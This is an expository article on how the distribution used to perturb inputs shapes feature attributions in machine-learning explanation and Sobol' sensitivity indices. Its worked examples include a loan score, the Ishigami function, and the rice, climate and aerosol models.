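# How the choice of perturbation distribution shapes conclusions in model explanation

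## How perturbing inputs explains a model

Model explanation is the study of how a trained model gets from its inputs to its predictions. A model here is a function that takes a list of input values, called features, and returns a number, such as a probability or a credit score. Modern models contain too many operations for anyone to work out one feature's role from their parameters, so many methods instead change (perturb) the inputs, run the model again and record how the output changes. These methods need no access to the model's inner workings, but someone has to choose the changed inputs.

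Even in a simple model, how much an input mattered depends on what it would otherwise have been. Suppose a bank's loan-scoring model adds two points for every thousand dollars of annual income, along with points for other things, and an applicant who earns $40,000 wants to know how much her income mattered. Compared with an income of zero, which hardly any applicant has, her income raised her score by 80 points. Compared with the average applicant's income of, say, $50,000, it lowered her score by 20 points, and compared with an income of $20,000, it raised her score by 40.

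Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, make the same point about linear models in general and show how arbitrary a comparison with zero can be. Their example is a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. Comparing a man with zero gives his gender no influence on his prediction if the data code "male" as 0, but in an otherwise equivalent model that codes "male" as 1, his gender lowers the prediction by 10. Comparing him with the average person removes the discrepancy, but that reference person is half male and half female.

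The 80, the −20 and the 40 are all attributions, which are numbers assigned to features for their share in a prediction or in the variation of predictions. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as this applicant's score, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A baseline is a single reference input whose values stand in for absent features, such as an application form filled with zeros or averages. Background data are a set of reference inputs, often rows of the training data, from which a method repeatedly draws replacement values before averaging the results.

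Either way, the changed inputs that the method feeds to the model come from a probability distribution, called the perturbation distribution. Even a baseline is such a distribution, with all its probability on one set of values, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*.

Replacing values can create combinations that cannot occur, even when each value is ordinary by itself. For example, giving a 22-year-old applicant the employment record of a 60-year-old can produce a 22-year-old with 38 years in the same job. An input whose combination of values has negligible probability under the data distribution is called an off-manifold input, because real data can be pictured as a thin surface (a manifold) inside the much larger space of possible inputs. The model still returns a score for such an input, and nothing in the output shows that the input is unrealistic.

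### Four choices in a perturbation method

Designing a perturbation method involves four choices: which features to change, what to replace them with, which output to measure, and how to summarise the changes. Covert and colleagues, who treat such methods as ways to simulate removing features, list nearly the same choices. They count three because their "summary technique" also determines which groups of features to remove, and they fit 26 published methods into the scheme. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) instead divides the work into stages: select data, alter feature values, run the model, and combine the predictions.

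Occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced for image classifiers in 2014, is the easiest perturbation method to picture. A grey square moves across the image, covering one patch at a time. The attribution of a patch is the drop in the class score when the square covers it.

Permutation importance is a global method. It shuffles one column of the dataset and measures how much the model's error over the whole dataset grows. If the column is income, each applicant keeps her own debts and age but gets somebody else's income. Leo Breiman proposed the method in 2001, and *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) credits Fisher, Rudin and Dominici with the version that works for any model.

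*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which changes many random subsets of a single case's features. It deletes words from a text, paints over patches of an image, or draws new values for the columns of a table. It then fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, giving more weight to perturbed cases closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as attributions.

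*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which explains a model's prediction for one case. In principle, SHAP considers every subset of the features. It usually replaces the features left out of a subset with values from background data. It then measures how the prediction changes and summarises the changes with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

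These choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build more than 60 new methods. A researcher can therefore change the replacement rule while keeping the other choices fixed, and several published methods already differ only in that rule. For example, prediction difference analysis measures the same output as occlusion and summarises it in the same way, but it fills the covered patch with values that are likely given the neighbouring pixels.

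Shapley-based methods also differ in how they replace absent features. The 2010 version of IME draws each absent feature uniformly from its whole range, so on the bank's data, incomes near the top would appear as often as ordinary ones. Quantitative Input Influence avoids that problem by drawing each absent feature separately from the values that occur in the data, but it can combine one applicant's age with another's years of employment. KernelSHAP, the usual practical form of SHAP, takes all the absent values from one real row, so they fit each other but may still conflict with the values the method has kept.

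*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) describes an experiment that fixes the model and changes only the sampling. For each of 250 predictions, it takes the 150 most similar training cases and computes one set of attributions by resampling those cases as complete rows and another by shuffling their columns independently. Shuffling keeps each feature's values but breaks the relationships between features, so any systematic difference between the two sets of attributions comes from the combinations of values. The comparison measures how sensitive an explanation is to the sampling, but doesn't show which version is correct.

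Some replacements only partly remove a feature. When LIME changes a categorical value in a table, it draws only from the other categories, so the replacement still depends on the original value. Covert and colleagues object to this, and to blurring images, because both keep some of the information they are meant to remove. A blurred mountain, for example, still looks like a mountain. Retraining the model without the feature would avoid invented values, but it requires a separate model for every subset of features, and the result describes those models rather than the one the bank uses.

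### The value function and the Shapley value

Changing one feature at a time can understate the importance of features that carry the same information. Removing either of two such features may barely change the score, so both receive attributions near zero even though the pair matters a great deal. Shapley-based methods use groups of features to address this.

Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features and $S$ any subset of them. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known or fixed. When all the features are known, $v(D)$ is the model's prediction for the applicant. When none are known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the expected output without any of her information, for instance the average score over the background data.

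The Shapley value turns $v$ into one number per feature. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, and Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the rise in profit when he joins those already there, averaged over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. For feature $i$ the formula is

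$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose that another of the bank's models has only two features, income and debt, and that for one applicant

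- $v(\varnothing)=50$
- $v(\{\text{income}\})=70$
- $v(\{\text{debt}\})=40$
- $v(\{\text{income},\text{debt}\})=45$

If income comes first, it raises the expected score from 50 to 70, a change of +20. If it comes after debt, it raises the score from 40 to 45, or +5. Income's attribution is the average of these changes, +12.5. Debt changes the score by −10 when it comes first and by −25 when it comes after income, so its attribution is −17.5. The two attributions sum to −5, the difference between her score of 45 and the starting point of 50.

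The sum always works out this way. The Shapley value is the only division that has this property and also gives equal shares to features with equal contributions, gives nothing to a feature that never changes $v$, and adds up correctly when one game is the sum of two others. This uniqueness is the main reason for its popularity, but it holds only for a given $v$. Of the four numbers above, only the 45 comes directly from running the model on the applicant's own form, while the other three depend on the values used to replace the missing features.

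Suppose a second analyst fills in the missing debt figure from applicants with similar incomes, who tend to owe more. She gets $v(\{\text{income}\})=38$ instead of 70, and the other three values are unchanged. Income now contributes −12 when it comes first and +5 when it follows debt, for an average of −3.5. Debt's average is −1.5. The total is still −5, and both analysts have applied the formula correctly to the same model. But income now hurts the applicant instead of helping, and it has replaced debt as the larger influence.

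Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using an expectation conditioned on the known features, then proposed ignoring the dependence between features to make the computation easier. This is how the field came to have both conditional and interventional Shapley values.

So the perturbation distribution can change an attribution's size, its rank among the other attributions, and its sign. An applicant would probably notice the sign first. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must give rejected applicants a notice with reasons. If those reasons come from attributions, a different distribution could change "your income was too low" to "your debts were too high". The same problem arises with images. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) explained a model that detects floods in satellite radar images and found that changing the shape of the covered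 patches, or the values that filled them, could produce contradictory maps of what had mattered.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes from a survey of the field that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question. This seems right mathematically, but the choice between explanations is still not a matter of taste. If a bank wants to know why an applicant scored below the average customer, a comparison with an income of zero does not answer that specific question.

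### Explanation as sensitivity analysis

Engineers and environmental scientists studied which inputs drive a model's output well before machine learning researchers did. Global sensitivity analysis is the study of how variation in a model's inputs, over their whole range, accounts for variation in its output. *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)* (Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad, 2026), a tribute to one of the field's most influential figures, traces his work to the question of how much of the uncertainty in the output each uncertain input causes. Local sensitivity analysis examines one setting of the inputs, while global sensitivity analysis varies them together and treats them as random, so the analyst must first choose a probability distribution for them.

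Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, argue that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis. Part of their case is that machine-learning researchers redeveloped Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 method under the name of partial dependence. Hoeffding's method splits a function into contributions from single inputs and groups of inputs, and it underlies Sobol' indices, which divide output variance among those inputs and groups.

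The formal part of Scholbeck and colleagues' argument matters more for perturbation methods. They treat the explanation method as a function whose inputs are the model, the method's settings and the data used to query the model. An analyst can then vary those inputs and watch the explanation change, just as she would vary the rainfall in a river simulation. They also think machine learning researchers have been imprecise about their aims. Sensitivity analysts distinguish finding the most important inputs from finding inputs they can safely hold constant, and choose their measures accordingly. In machine learning, the method often ends up defining what "importance" means.

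The two fields differ in one way that affects the choice of distribution. Analysts can often validly run a simulation built from physical laws at any combination of inputs. A trained model is fitted only to the combinations in its data, and its predictions elsewhere need not reflect any real process. One reply is that even an odd prediction accurately shows what the model does, which is what someone diagnosing it wants to know. Scholbeck and colleagues grant that this has some justification, but ask what an explanation is worth if the model no longer describes anything real. They suggest that sensitivity analysis could learn from machine learning how to handle correlated inputs, because its own methods for them, including Shapley values, are still immature. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful. Their survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*,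 reports that explanation methods from machine learning often handle highly correlated inputs poorly when engineers apply them to simulations.

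## Sobol' indices and the input distribution they assume

Sobol' indices avoid the difficulty with correlated inputs by assuming that the inputs are independent, so that knowing an applicant's income, for example, reveals nothing about her debts. The analyst gives each input its own probability distribution, and the variance of the model's output then splits exactly into shares for single inputs and for groups of inputs acting together. But those shares depend on the chosen distributions as well as on the model. In the field's best-known test function, changing the distribution moves one input from having no effect of its own to ranking second.

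### Splitting the variance

The method grew out of the statistics of experiments. *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices* (2012) traces the analysis of variance (ANOVA) to Fisher and Mackenzie, who in 1923 divided the variance of a quantity among combinations of experimental factors. Their factors had a finite number of settings. Hoeffding extended the idea to functions of continuous inputs, and the result is the functional ANOVA expansion. For a model $f$ with $n$ independent inputs $X_1,\dots,X_n$, it is

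$$f(X)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(X_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(X_i,X_j)+\dots+f_{12\dots n}(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

The constant $f_0=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ is the average output. The other terms are effect functions, which the analyst builds up from averages:

$$f_i(x_i)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_i=x_i]-f_0,$$

$$f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_i=x_i,X_j=x_j]-f_i(x_i)-f_j(x_j)-f_0,$$

and so on for larger groups. Each one holds whatever the smaller groups leave unexplained.

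These averages are the same as the value function used earlier. In the first analyst's version of the two-feature loan model, the effect function at this applicant's values is +20 for income and −10 for debt. Her score was 5 points below the average, so the interaction between income and debt is −5 − 20 + 10 = −15. The Shapley value divides this interaction equally between the two features, which gives the attributions found earlier, +12.5 for income and −17.5 for debt.

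Every effect function averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Two different effect functions always differ in at least one input, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. (This step needs independence.) So when the analyst squares the expansion and takes the average, all the cross terms vanish and only a sum of variances remains:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\sum_i V_i+\sum_{i<j}V_{ij}+\dots+V_{12\dots n},$$

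where each $V$ is the variance of the matching effect function. Dividing by the total gives the shares. The first-order Sobol' index is the share of output variance explained by one input alone,

$$S_i=\frac{V_i}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_i])}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

The total Sobol' index $T_i$ adds every interaction in which the input takes part. With $X_{\sim i}$ standing for all the inputs except $X_i$,

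$$T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid X_{\sim i})]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains once every input except $X_i$ is known. The first-order indices sum to at most 1, and the total indices sum to at least 1 because an interaction between two inputs counts towards the total index of each.

The two indices have different practical uses. *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022), a guide to the authors' software package for computing the indices, describes $S_i$ as the fraction by which the output variance would shrink, on average, if the analyst could fix the input at its true value. $S_i$ therefore helps the analyst choose which input to measure better, but it is a poor guide to which inputs are safe to ignore. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives the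 example of two chemical elements that matter mainly through compounds containing both. Each element has a small first-order index, while the index for their interaction is large.

The total index $T_i$ is the right measure for deciding whether to ignore an input, and Sobol′ proved bounds on the error from fixing that input at one value. The mean squared error of the simplified model, as a fraction of the output variance, is at least $T_i$. If an analyst draws the fixed value at random from the input's distribution, this fraction is below $3T_i$ with a probability of at least one half.

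### Estimating the indices

Analysts usually can't calculate these averages by hand, so they estimate them from random draws. The obvious method is a nested loop that fixes income at one value, runs the model many times while the other inputs vary, averages the scores, and repeats this for many values of income. With ten inputs, a thousand values of each and a thousand runs per value, that takes ten million runs. A full decomposition would take even more, because it has a term for each of the 1,023 groups that ten inputs can form.

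Sobol′ thought the indices themselves "more or less evident" and regarded the algorithm for estimating them as the real breakthrough. The procedure, which analysts call pick-and-freeze, goes as follows in its now usual form:

1. Draw two independent tables of inputs, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and $n$ columns.
2. For each input $i$, make a hybrid table $A^{(i)}$ by copying $A$ and replacing its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$.
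3. Run the model on every row of $A$, $B$ and the $n$ hybrids, which takes $N(n+2)$ runs.

A row of the hybrid shares only input $i$ with the same row of $B$, and it differs only in input $i$ from the same row of $A$. Comparing the hybrid with $B$ therefore isolates what input $i$ does alone, and comparing it with $A$ isolates everything in which input $i$ takes part:

$$V_i\approx\frac1N\sum_{r=1}^N f(B)_r\,f(A^{(i)})_r-f_0^2,$$

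$$T_i\operatorname{Var}(f)\approx\frac1{2N}\sum_{r=1}^N\bigl[f(A)_r-f(A^{(i)})_r\bigr]^2.$$

The first formula works because, once $X_i$ is fixed, the two outputs are independent and have the same mean, $\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_i]$. Their expected product is the square of that mean, and averaging over $X_i$ gives $V_i+f_0^2$. In the second formula, the two outputs use separate draws of $X_i$ but the same values of the other inputs, and half the expected squared difference between two independent draws is their variance. With ten inputs and $N=1{,}000$, computing both sets of indices takes 12,000 runs.

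The hybrid tables are perturbed inputs, much like the shuffled columns of permutation importance, and can contain the same impossible rows if the real inputs are correlated. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of research that values the flexibility to delay or change an investment, found that Sobol' indices were the only variance-based method used in that research and warned that the most popular estimators cannot handle dependent inputs. Dependence also brings back the cross terms in the variance, which is one reason researchers later invented Shapley effects.

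### Where the distribution enters

Every expectation and variance in these formulas is taken over the input distribution, including the variance in the denominator. An input's index can therefore change when only another input's distribution changes.

Suppose a loan score adds two points for every thousand dollars of income and subtracts three for every thousand dollars of debt, and that income and debt are independent, each with a standard deviation of $10,000. Income contributes $(2\times10)^2=400$ to the score's variance and debt contributes $(3\times10)^2=900$, so their Sobol' indices are 0.31 and 0.69. If the standard deviation of income is $30,000 instead, income contributes 3,600 and the indices become 0.80 and 0.20, even though the scoring rule and the distribution of debt are unchanged.

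*On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering* (Cousin, Janon and colleagues, 2014) generalises this example to models without interactions in which the output rises with an input at a constant or growing rate. Widening the input's distribution, in a sense the paper defines precisely, never lowers that input's index or raises any other input's, provided that the wider distribution starts no lower than the narrower one.

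An input's total index also depends on where its distribution is located. Another of their examples uses the model $\exp(\exp(X_1))\exp(X_2)\exp(X_3)$. When all three inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the total index of $X_1$ is about 0.65. Moving $X_1$ to the slightly narrower range [1, 1.9] raises its total index to about 0.90, because the function is much steeper there.

Sobol′ wrote his definitions for inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. They can be used with any other distribution, because applying that distribution's quantile function $F^{-1}$ to a uniform number $u$ gives a draw from it. For instance, $u=0.5$ gives the median. But the analyst then decomposes $f(F_1^{-1}(u_1),\dots,F_n^{-1}(u_n))$, which is a different function of $u$ when the distribution changes. The uniform distribution is therefore not a neutral default, although the definitions can make it look like one.

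In practice, analysts usually choose independent uniform distributions, according to *Uncertainty Estimation of the Optimal Decision with Application to Cure Process Optimization* (2025). Most tests of the estimators also use them. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, cite evidence that the input distribution can affect the estimators' accuracy enough to overturn rankings. They therefore compared eight estimators of the total index while randomly varying the distribution, the test function and the number of runs. The squared-difference formula above was among the most accurate.

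### The Ishigami function under three distributions

Ishigami and Homma published the function in 1990:

$$f=\sin(x_1)\,(1+b\,x_3^4)+a\sin^2(x_2).$$

*Ishigami Function* (Virtual Library of Simulation Experiments) gives independent uniform distributions on $[-\pi,\pi]$ as the usual choice for the inputs, and $a=7$, $b=0.1$ as common parameter values. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2017) keeps those parameter values and adds two other input distributions, the standard normal and the uniform on $[0,\pi]$.

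The function is simple enough to decompose by hand. Write $P=\sin(X_1)$ and $Q=1+0.1X_3^4$, so that $f=PQ+7\sin^2(X_2)$. Averaging over the other inputs gives the effect functions $f_1=(P-\mathbb{E}P)\,\mathbb{E}Q$, $f_3=\mathbb{E}P\,(Q-\mathbb{E}Q)$ and $f_{13}=(P-\mathbb{E}P)(Q-\mathbb{E}Q)$. Their variances, along with that of the separate $x_2$ term, are

$$V_1=(\mathbb{E}Q)^2\operatorname{Var}P,\qquad V_3=(\mathbb{E}P)^2\operatorname{Var}Q,$$

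$$V_{13}=\operatorname{Var}P\operatorname{Var}Q,\qquad V_2=49\operatorname{Var}(\sin^2X_2).$$

For the uniform distribution on $[-\pi,\pi]$, the sine has mean 0 and variance 1/2. The mean of $X_3^4$ is $\pi^4/5$, so $\mathbb{E}Q=2.948$, and $\operatorname{Var}Q=0.01(\pi^8/9-\pi^8/25)=6.747$. This gives $V_1=4.346$, $V_2=49/8=6.125$, $V_3=0$ and $V_{13}=3.374$, for a total variance of 13.845. The other two columns of the table follow the same way.

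| | Uniform on $[-\pi,\pi]$ | Standard normal | Uniform on $[0,\pi]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $P$ | 0 | 0 | 0.637 |
| Variance of $P$ | 0.500 | 0.432 | 0.095 |
| Mean of $Q$ | 2.948 | 1.300 | 2.948 |
| Variance of $Q$ | 6.747 | 0.960 | 6.747 |
| $V_2$ | 6.125 | 5.903 | 6.125 |
| Output variance | 13.845 | 7.048 | 10.322 |
| $S_1$ | 0.314 | 0.104 | 0.080 |
| $S_2$ | 0.442 | 0.837 | 0.593 |
| $S_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.265 |
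| $S_{13}$ | 0.244 | 0.059 | 0.062 |
| $T_1$ | 0.558 | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| $T_2$ | 0.442 | 0.837 | 0.593 |
| $T_3$ | 0.244 | 0.059 | 0.327 |

Even under the usual distribution, the most important input depends on the index. The input $x_2$ has the largest first-order index, but $x_1$ has the largest total index (0.558, compared with 0.442 for $x_2$) because of its large interaction with $x_3$.

Although the normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, it makes the fourth power of $x_3$ matter less than the uniform distribution does. About 95% of normal draws fall between −2 and 2, where $Q$ stays below 2.6. The uniform distribution puts 36% of its draws outside that interval, where $Q$ reaches as high as 10.7. Because $Q is mostly small under the normal distribution, $x_1$ and the interaction each contribute far less variance than they do under the uniform. The variance due to $x_2$ falls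 only slightly, so its share nearly doubles, from 0.442 to 0.837, because the total variance has halved.

Under the usual distribution, $x_3$ has no first-order effect because the interaction averages out. Raising $x_3$ from 0 to 3 raises the output when $\sin(x_1)$ is positive and lowers it when $\sin(x_1)$ is negative, and the two cases are equally common on $[-\pi,\pi]$. In a scatterplot of the output against $x_3$, like the one Puy and colleagues draw for *sensobol*, the average stays flat while the points spread out at both ends. On $[0,\pi]$ the sine is never negative, so the effects don't cancel and $x_3$ accounts for 26.5% of the variance by itself.

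The input $x_3$ rises from zero to second place entirely because the distribution of $x_1$ changed. The new ranges of $x_2$ and $x_3$ have no effect, because $\sin^2(x_2)$ and $x_3^4$ are even functions and so have the same distributions on $[0,\pi]$ as on $[-\pi,\pi]$. An analyst who moved only $x_1$ to $[0,\pi]$ would get exactly the third column.

Borgonovo and colleagues wrongly call $x_3$ the least important input under all three distributions. Their own table gives it 0.26 on $[0,\pi]$, against 0.08 for $x_1$. They are right that $x_2$ has the highest first-order index throughout.

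### Distributions that agree

Some changes to the input distribution do not change the expansion. Borgonovo and colleagues define a core as a set of input distributions that all give a model the same effect functions, at least at the points the distributions have in common. Each distribution belongs to exactly one core, so an analyst considering several distributions has as many different expansions as there are cores among them.

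Cores are hard to find in general, but easy to find when the model is a sum of products of one-input functions, as the Ishigami function is. Distributions then belong to the same core whenever they give each of those functions the same average. For example, narrowing $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $[-\pi/2,\pi/2]$ keeps the averages of $\sin(x_1)$ and $\sin^2(x_2)$ at 0 and 1/2, so the expansion stays the same. Some models used to assess the risk of failure in complex technology are sums of products of the inputs themselves, which are the probabilities of basic events. For those models, distributions that give each input the same mean belong to the same core.

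Belonging to the same core does not guarantee the same indices. Narrowing $x_1$ further, to $[-\pi/4,\pi/4]$, while leaving the other inputs on $[-\pi,\pi]$ keeps the average of $\sin(x_1)$ at zero and the effect functions unchanged, but lowers the variance of $\sin(x_1)$ from 0.5 to 0.18. The first-order index of $x_1$ drops from 0.314 to 0.177, and that of $x_2$ rises from 0.442 to 0.686. The indices change because they depend on how much each input varies as well as on its effect function, which describes how the average output changes with that input.

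The direction of an effect is more robust to the choice of input distribution than its size is. Borgonovo and colleagues show that if a model is monotonic, so that raising any input never lowers the output, then every first-order effect function is also non-decreasing under any distribution with independent inputs. This is because an effect function is an average of curves, one for each setting of the other inputs, and an average of curves that never fall cannot fall. Changing the distribution changes the weights in the average but not the direction of any curve. The same argument applies to an input that only lowers the output, such as debt in the loan score.

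If a model is not monotonic, changing the input distribution can even reverse the direction of an input's average effect. In the Ishigami function with $x_3$ on $[0,\pi]$, the average output rises with $x_3$ if $x_1$ is uniform on $[0,\pi]$, falls if $x_1$ is uniform on $[-\pi,0]$, and stays flat if $x_1$ is uniform on both intervals combined. The first-order index of $x_3$ is 0.265 in both of the first two cases, so an analyst cannot detect the reversal from the index. Effect functions under one distribution cannot establish monotonicity either. A curve that both rises and falls proves that the model is not monotonic, but a curve may rise steadily just because the cases where the output falls were rare or cancelled out.

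Rankings, however, can change with the input distribution even in a monotonic model. In the linear loan score, a wider spread of incomes moved income from second place to first. Some rankings are stable in practice. Borgonovo and colleagues found that the same input ranked first under all 19 distributions they tried in DICE, a model of the climate and the economy. But to find that out, they had to compute the indices under each distribution, which they did with a fast approximation of the model. In other cases, an analyst can instead reweight existing model runs.

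## What crop, climate and economic models show when the distribution is varied

A large simulation contains many parameters that scientists know only roughly, such as the temperature below which rice stops growing. In a sensitivity analysis, these parameters are the inputs, and their distributions represent the analyst's uncertainty about the true values. These distributions are harder to check than the distribution of income among a bank's applicants, because a growth threshold has a single true value rather than a population to count. Two competent analysts may therefore give it different ranges. Researchers have tested how much such differences matter in models of rice growth, of the economy and climate, and of particles in the atmosphere.

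### Where the ranges come from

Uniform distributions, the usual choice, still need a lower and an upper bound, which many analysts take from earlier publications. Yeste, Melsen and colleagues (2026) did this for three models of river flow in *Machine learning metamodelling for global sensitivity analysis*. The bounds can be very wide. In one model, the maximum amount of water the soil can hold ranges from 1 to 2,000 millimetres.

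If the literature is thin, analysts can use expert elicitation, asking specialists in each process what values they consider plausible. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, describe how statisticians and specialists did this together for three environmental simulators. They set ranges, ran the simulator and adjusted the ranges based on the results. In STICS, a crop model with about 200 parameters, some combinations grew plants with an unreasonable leaf area, more than six square metres per square metre of ground. The team tightened the bounds on two parameters to prevent this, even though leaf area was not an output they were studying. They warn that a range extending into unreasonable values can give a considerably different ranking of parameters from a narrower one.

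The team could instead have kept the wide ranges and discarded the runs with too many leaves. But high values of one parameter might then remain only in runs with low values of another. The inputs would be correlated, and the variance could no longer be attributed cleanly to individual inputs. Newman and colleagues say that researchers are still studying how such filtering affects the results.

Some combinations of parameter values are impossible even in a simulation built from physical laws. VIC, one of the models that Yeste and colleagues used, fails if independent draws make the second soil layer thinner than the first. They avoided this by drawing the thickness of the first layer and how much thicker the second is.

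### The WARM rice model

Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, tested how much the results for WARM, a rice growth model, depend on which publications an analyst consults. They generated many alternative parameter distributions and ran a Sobol' analysis under each one.

Paleari and Confalonieri based their alternative distributions on the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time and recalculates a statistic from the rest. Suppose five publications put the temperature below which rice stops growing at 10, 11, 12, 12 and 15 °C. The mean is 12 °C, but it falls to 11.25 °C without the highest value and rises to 12.5 °C without the lowest. The researchers calculated such statistics from published parameter values and used their spread to generate distributions that analysts who had read different publications might have chosen.

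The two most important parameters swapped ranks in 22% of cases. That is a lot for such a mild change, since leaving out one source usually moves a mean only slightly. It is also a lot for WARM, which Paleari and Confalonieri describe as having very low plasticity, meaning that its sensitivities change little between growing conditions. But a swap between nearly tied parameters counts the same as one between parameters that were far apart, so the 22% does not measure how badly an analyst might have misjudged either parameter.

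The results depended mainly on the distributions of parameters that had nonlinear effects or interacted with others. This is consistent with the Ishigami function, where moving the range of $x_1$ gave $x_3$ an effect of its own only because the two interact. In a linear model without interactions, moving an input's range without widening it would not change any input's effect.

The choice of sensitivity method seems to matter less for WARM. In *Comparison of sensitivity analysis techniques*, Confalonieri, Bellocchi and colleagues (2010) applied several methods to the model and found significant agreement between the rankings, with few exceptions. The simplest method gave results comparable to those from methods that needed much more computation. Newman and colleagues also found generally high agreement among seven methods applied to their three simulators. These results are not directly comparable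 with the 22%, because two rankings can agree well overall even if their top two entries are reversed.

The WARM procedure needs enough published values to resample. Newman and colleagues did not use it because they considered the literature on their simulators too limited or not applicable, and they do not recommend a substitute.

### The DICE climate-economy model

DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy) is the economist William Nordhaus's model of how economic activity warms the planet and how that warming harms the economy. In 2008 Nordhaus gave probability distributions to eight of its inputs. He called these distributions "judgmental" and expected other researchers to assess them differently. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a count of 19 distributions that researchers had proposed within ten years for just one input, climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling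 of carbon dioxide.

The 19 distributions that Borgonovo and colleagues themselves tested are Nordhaus's original and 18 variations on it. Sixteen of the variations lower or raise the standard deviation of a single input, following an earlier study that let the standard deviations fall by 50% or rise by 20%. Of the other two, one has all eight standard deviations at their lowest and the other has them all at their highest. The output is the rise in temperature by 2100 without any climate policy.

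| Input | Rank by first-order index |
|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 1st under all 19 |
| Cost of a backstop technology, which could replace fossil fuels entirely | 2nd under 16, 3rd under two, 4th under one |
| Level at which world population settles | 2nd under three, 3rd under 16 |
| A parameter of the carbon cycle | 6th under all 19 |
| Growth in productivity | 7th under all 19 |
| Total fossil fuel available | 8th under all 19 |

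Climate sensitivity still ranked first in DICE after its standard deviation was halved. Interactions account for less than a tenth of the variance, so if its effect is roughly linear, as effects are in the loan score, the halving cut its contribution to about a quarter. In that case, its original contribution was at least about four times that of the backstop cost.

But the test was less demanding than one might expect from 19 distributions. In a linear model, scaling all the standard deviations by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged, so the last two distributions were unlikely to change the ranking. None of the 19 narrows the distribution of climate sensitivity while widening that of another input. Climate sensitivity would stay first under such a change only if its original contribution were nearly six times the other input's. The test also left the means unchanged and kept the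 inputs independent. The result is good evidence that the top rank does not depend on the exact spread of any one input, but not that it would hold under every distribution a climate scientist might defend.

Running DICE 10,000 times under Nordhaus's distributions took about 12 hours on an ordinary computer. For the other 18 distributions, Borgonovo and colleagues replaced DICE with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model. The emulator had an $R^2$ of 0.97 against DICE, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They caution that an emulator can be inaccurate for inputs outside the range of its training runs. Their wider distributions have a milder version of this problem because they draw more often from the extremes, where the original sample had few runs.

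### Emulators and the aerosol model

An emulator saved a few days with DICE, but many climate models are too slow for a sensitivity analysis without one. Carslaw, Lee and colleagues studied such a model in *Large contribution of natural aerosols to uncertainty in indirect forcing* (2013). Aerosols are tiny airborne particles from sources such as sea spray, volcanoes, fires and burning fuel. Cloud droplets form on them, so extra particles can make clouds reflect more sunlight. The resulting change in the Earth's energy balance since pre-industrial times is called a forcing. Carslaw and colleagues estimated it at −1.16 watts per square metre, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to −0.7, and wanted to know which uncertain parameters made the interval so wide.

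The study varied 28 parameters over ranges set by expert elicitation. Emissions of dimethyl sulphide, a gas from marine organisms, ranged from half to twice the standard estimate, consistent with the differences between published emission schemes. Sulphur dioxide emissions from human activity ranged from 40% below to 50% above the standard estimate. The range for organic particles formed from the gases that plants give off covered the values measured around the world.

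The pick-and-freeze procedure with 1,000 rows would have required 30,000 parameter combinations, each with a year-long simulation of both the pre-industrial and the present-day atmosphere. Carslaw and colleagues ran only 168 combinations, spread evenly through the ranges, and trained a Gaussian process emulator on the results. The emulator predicts the output for an untried combination from the outputs for similar ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. After checking it against 84 further runs, they evaluated it at 140,000 points to calculate the shares of variance.

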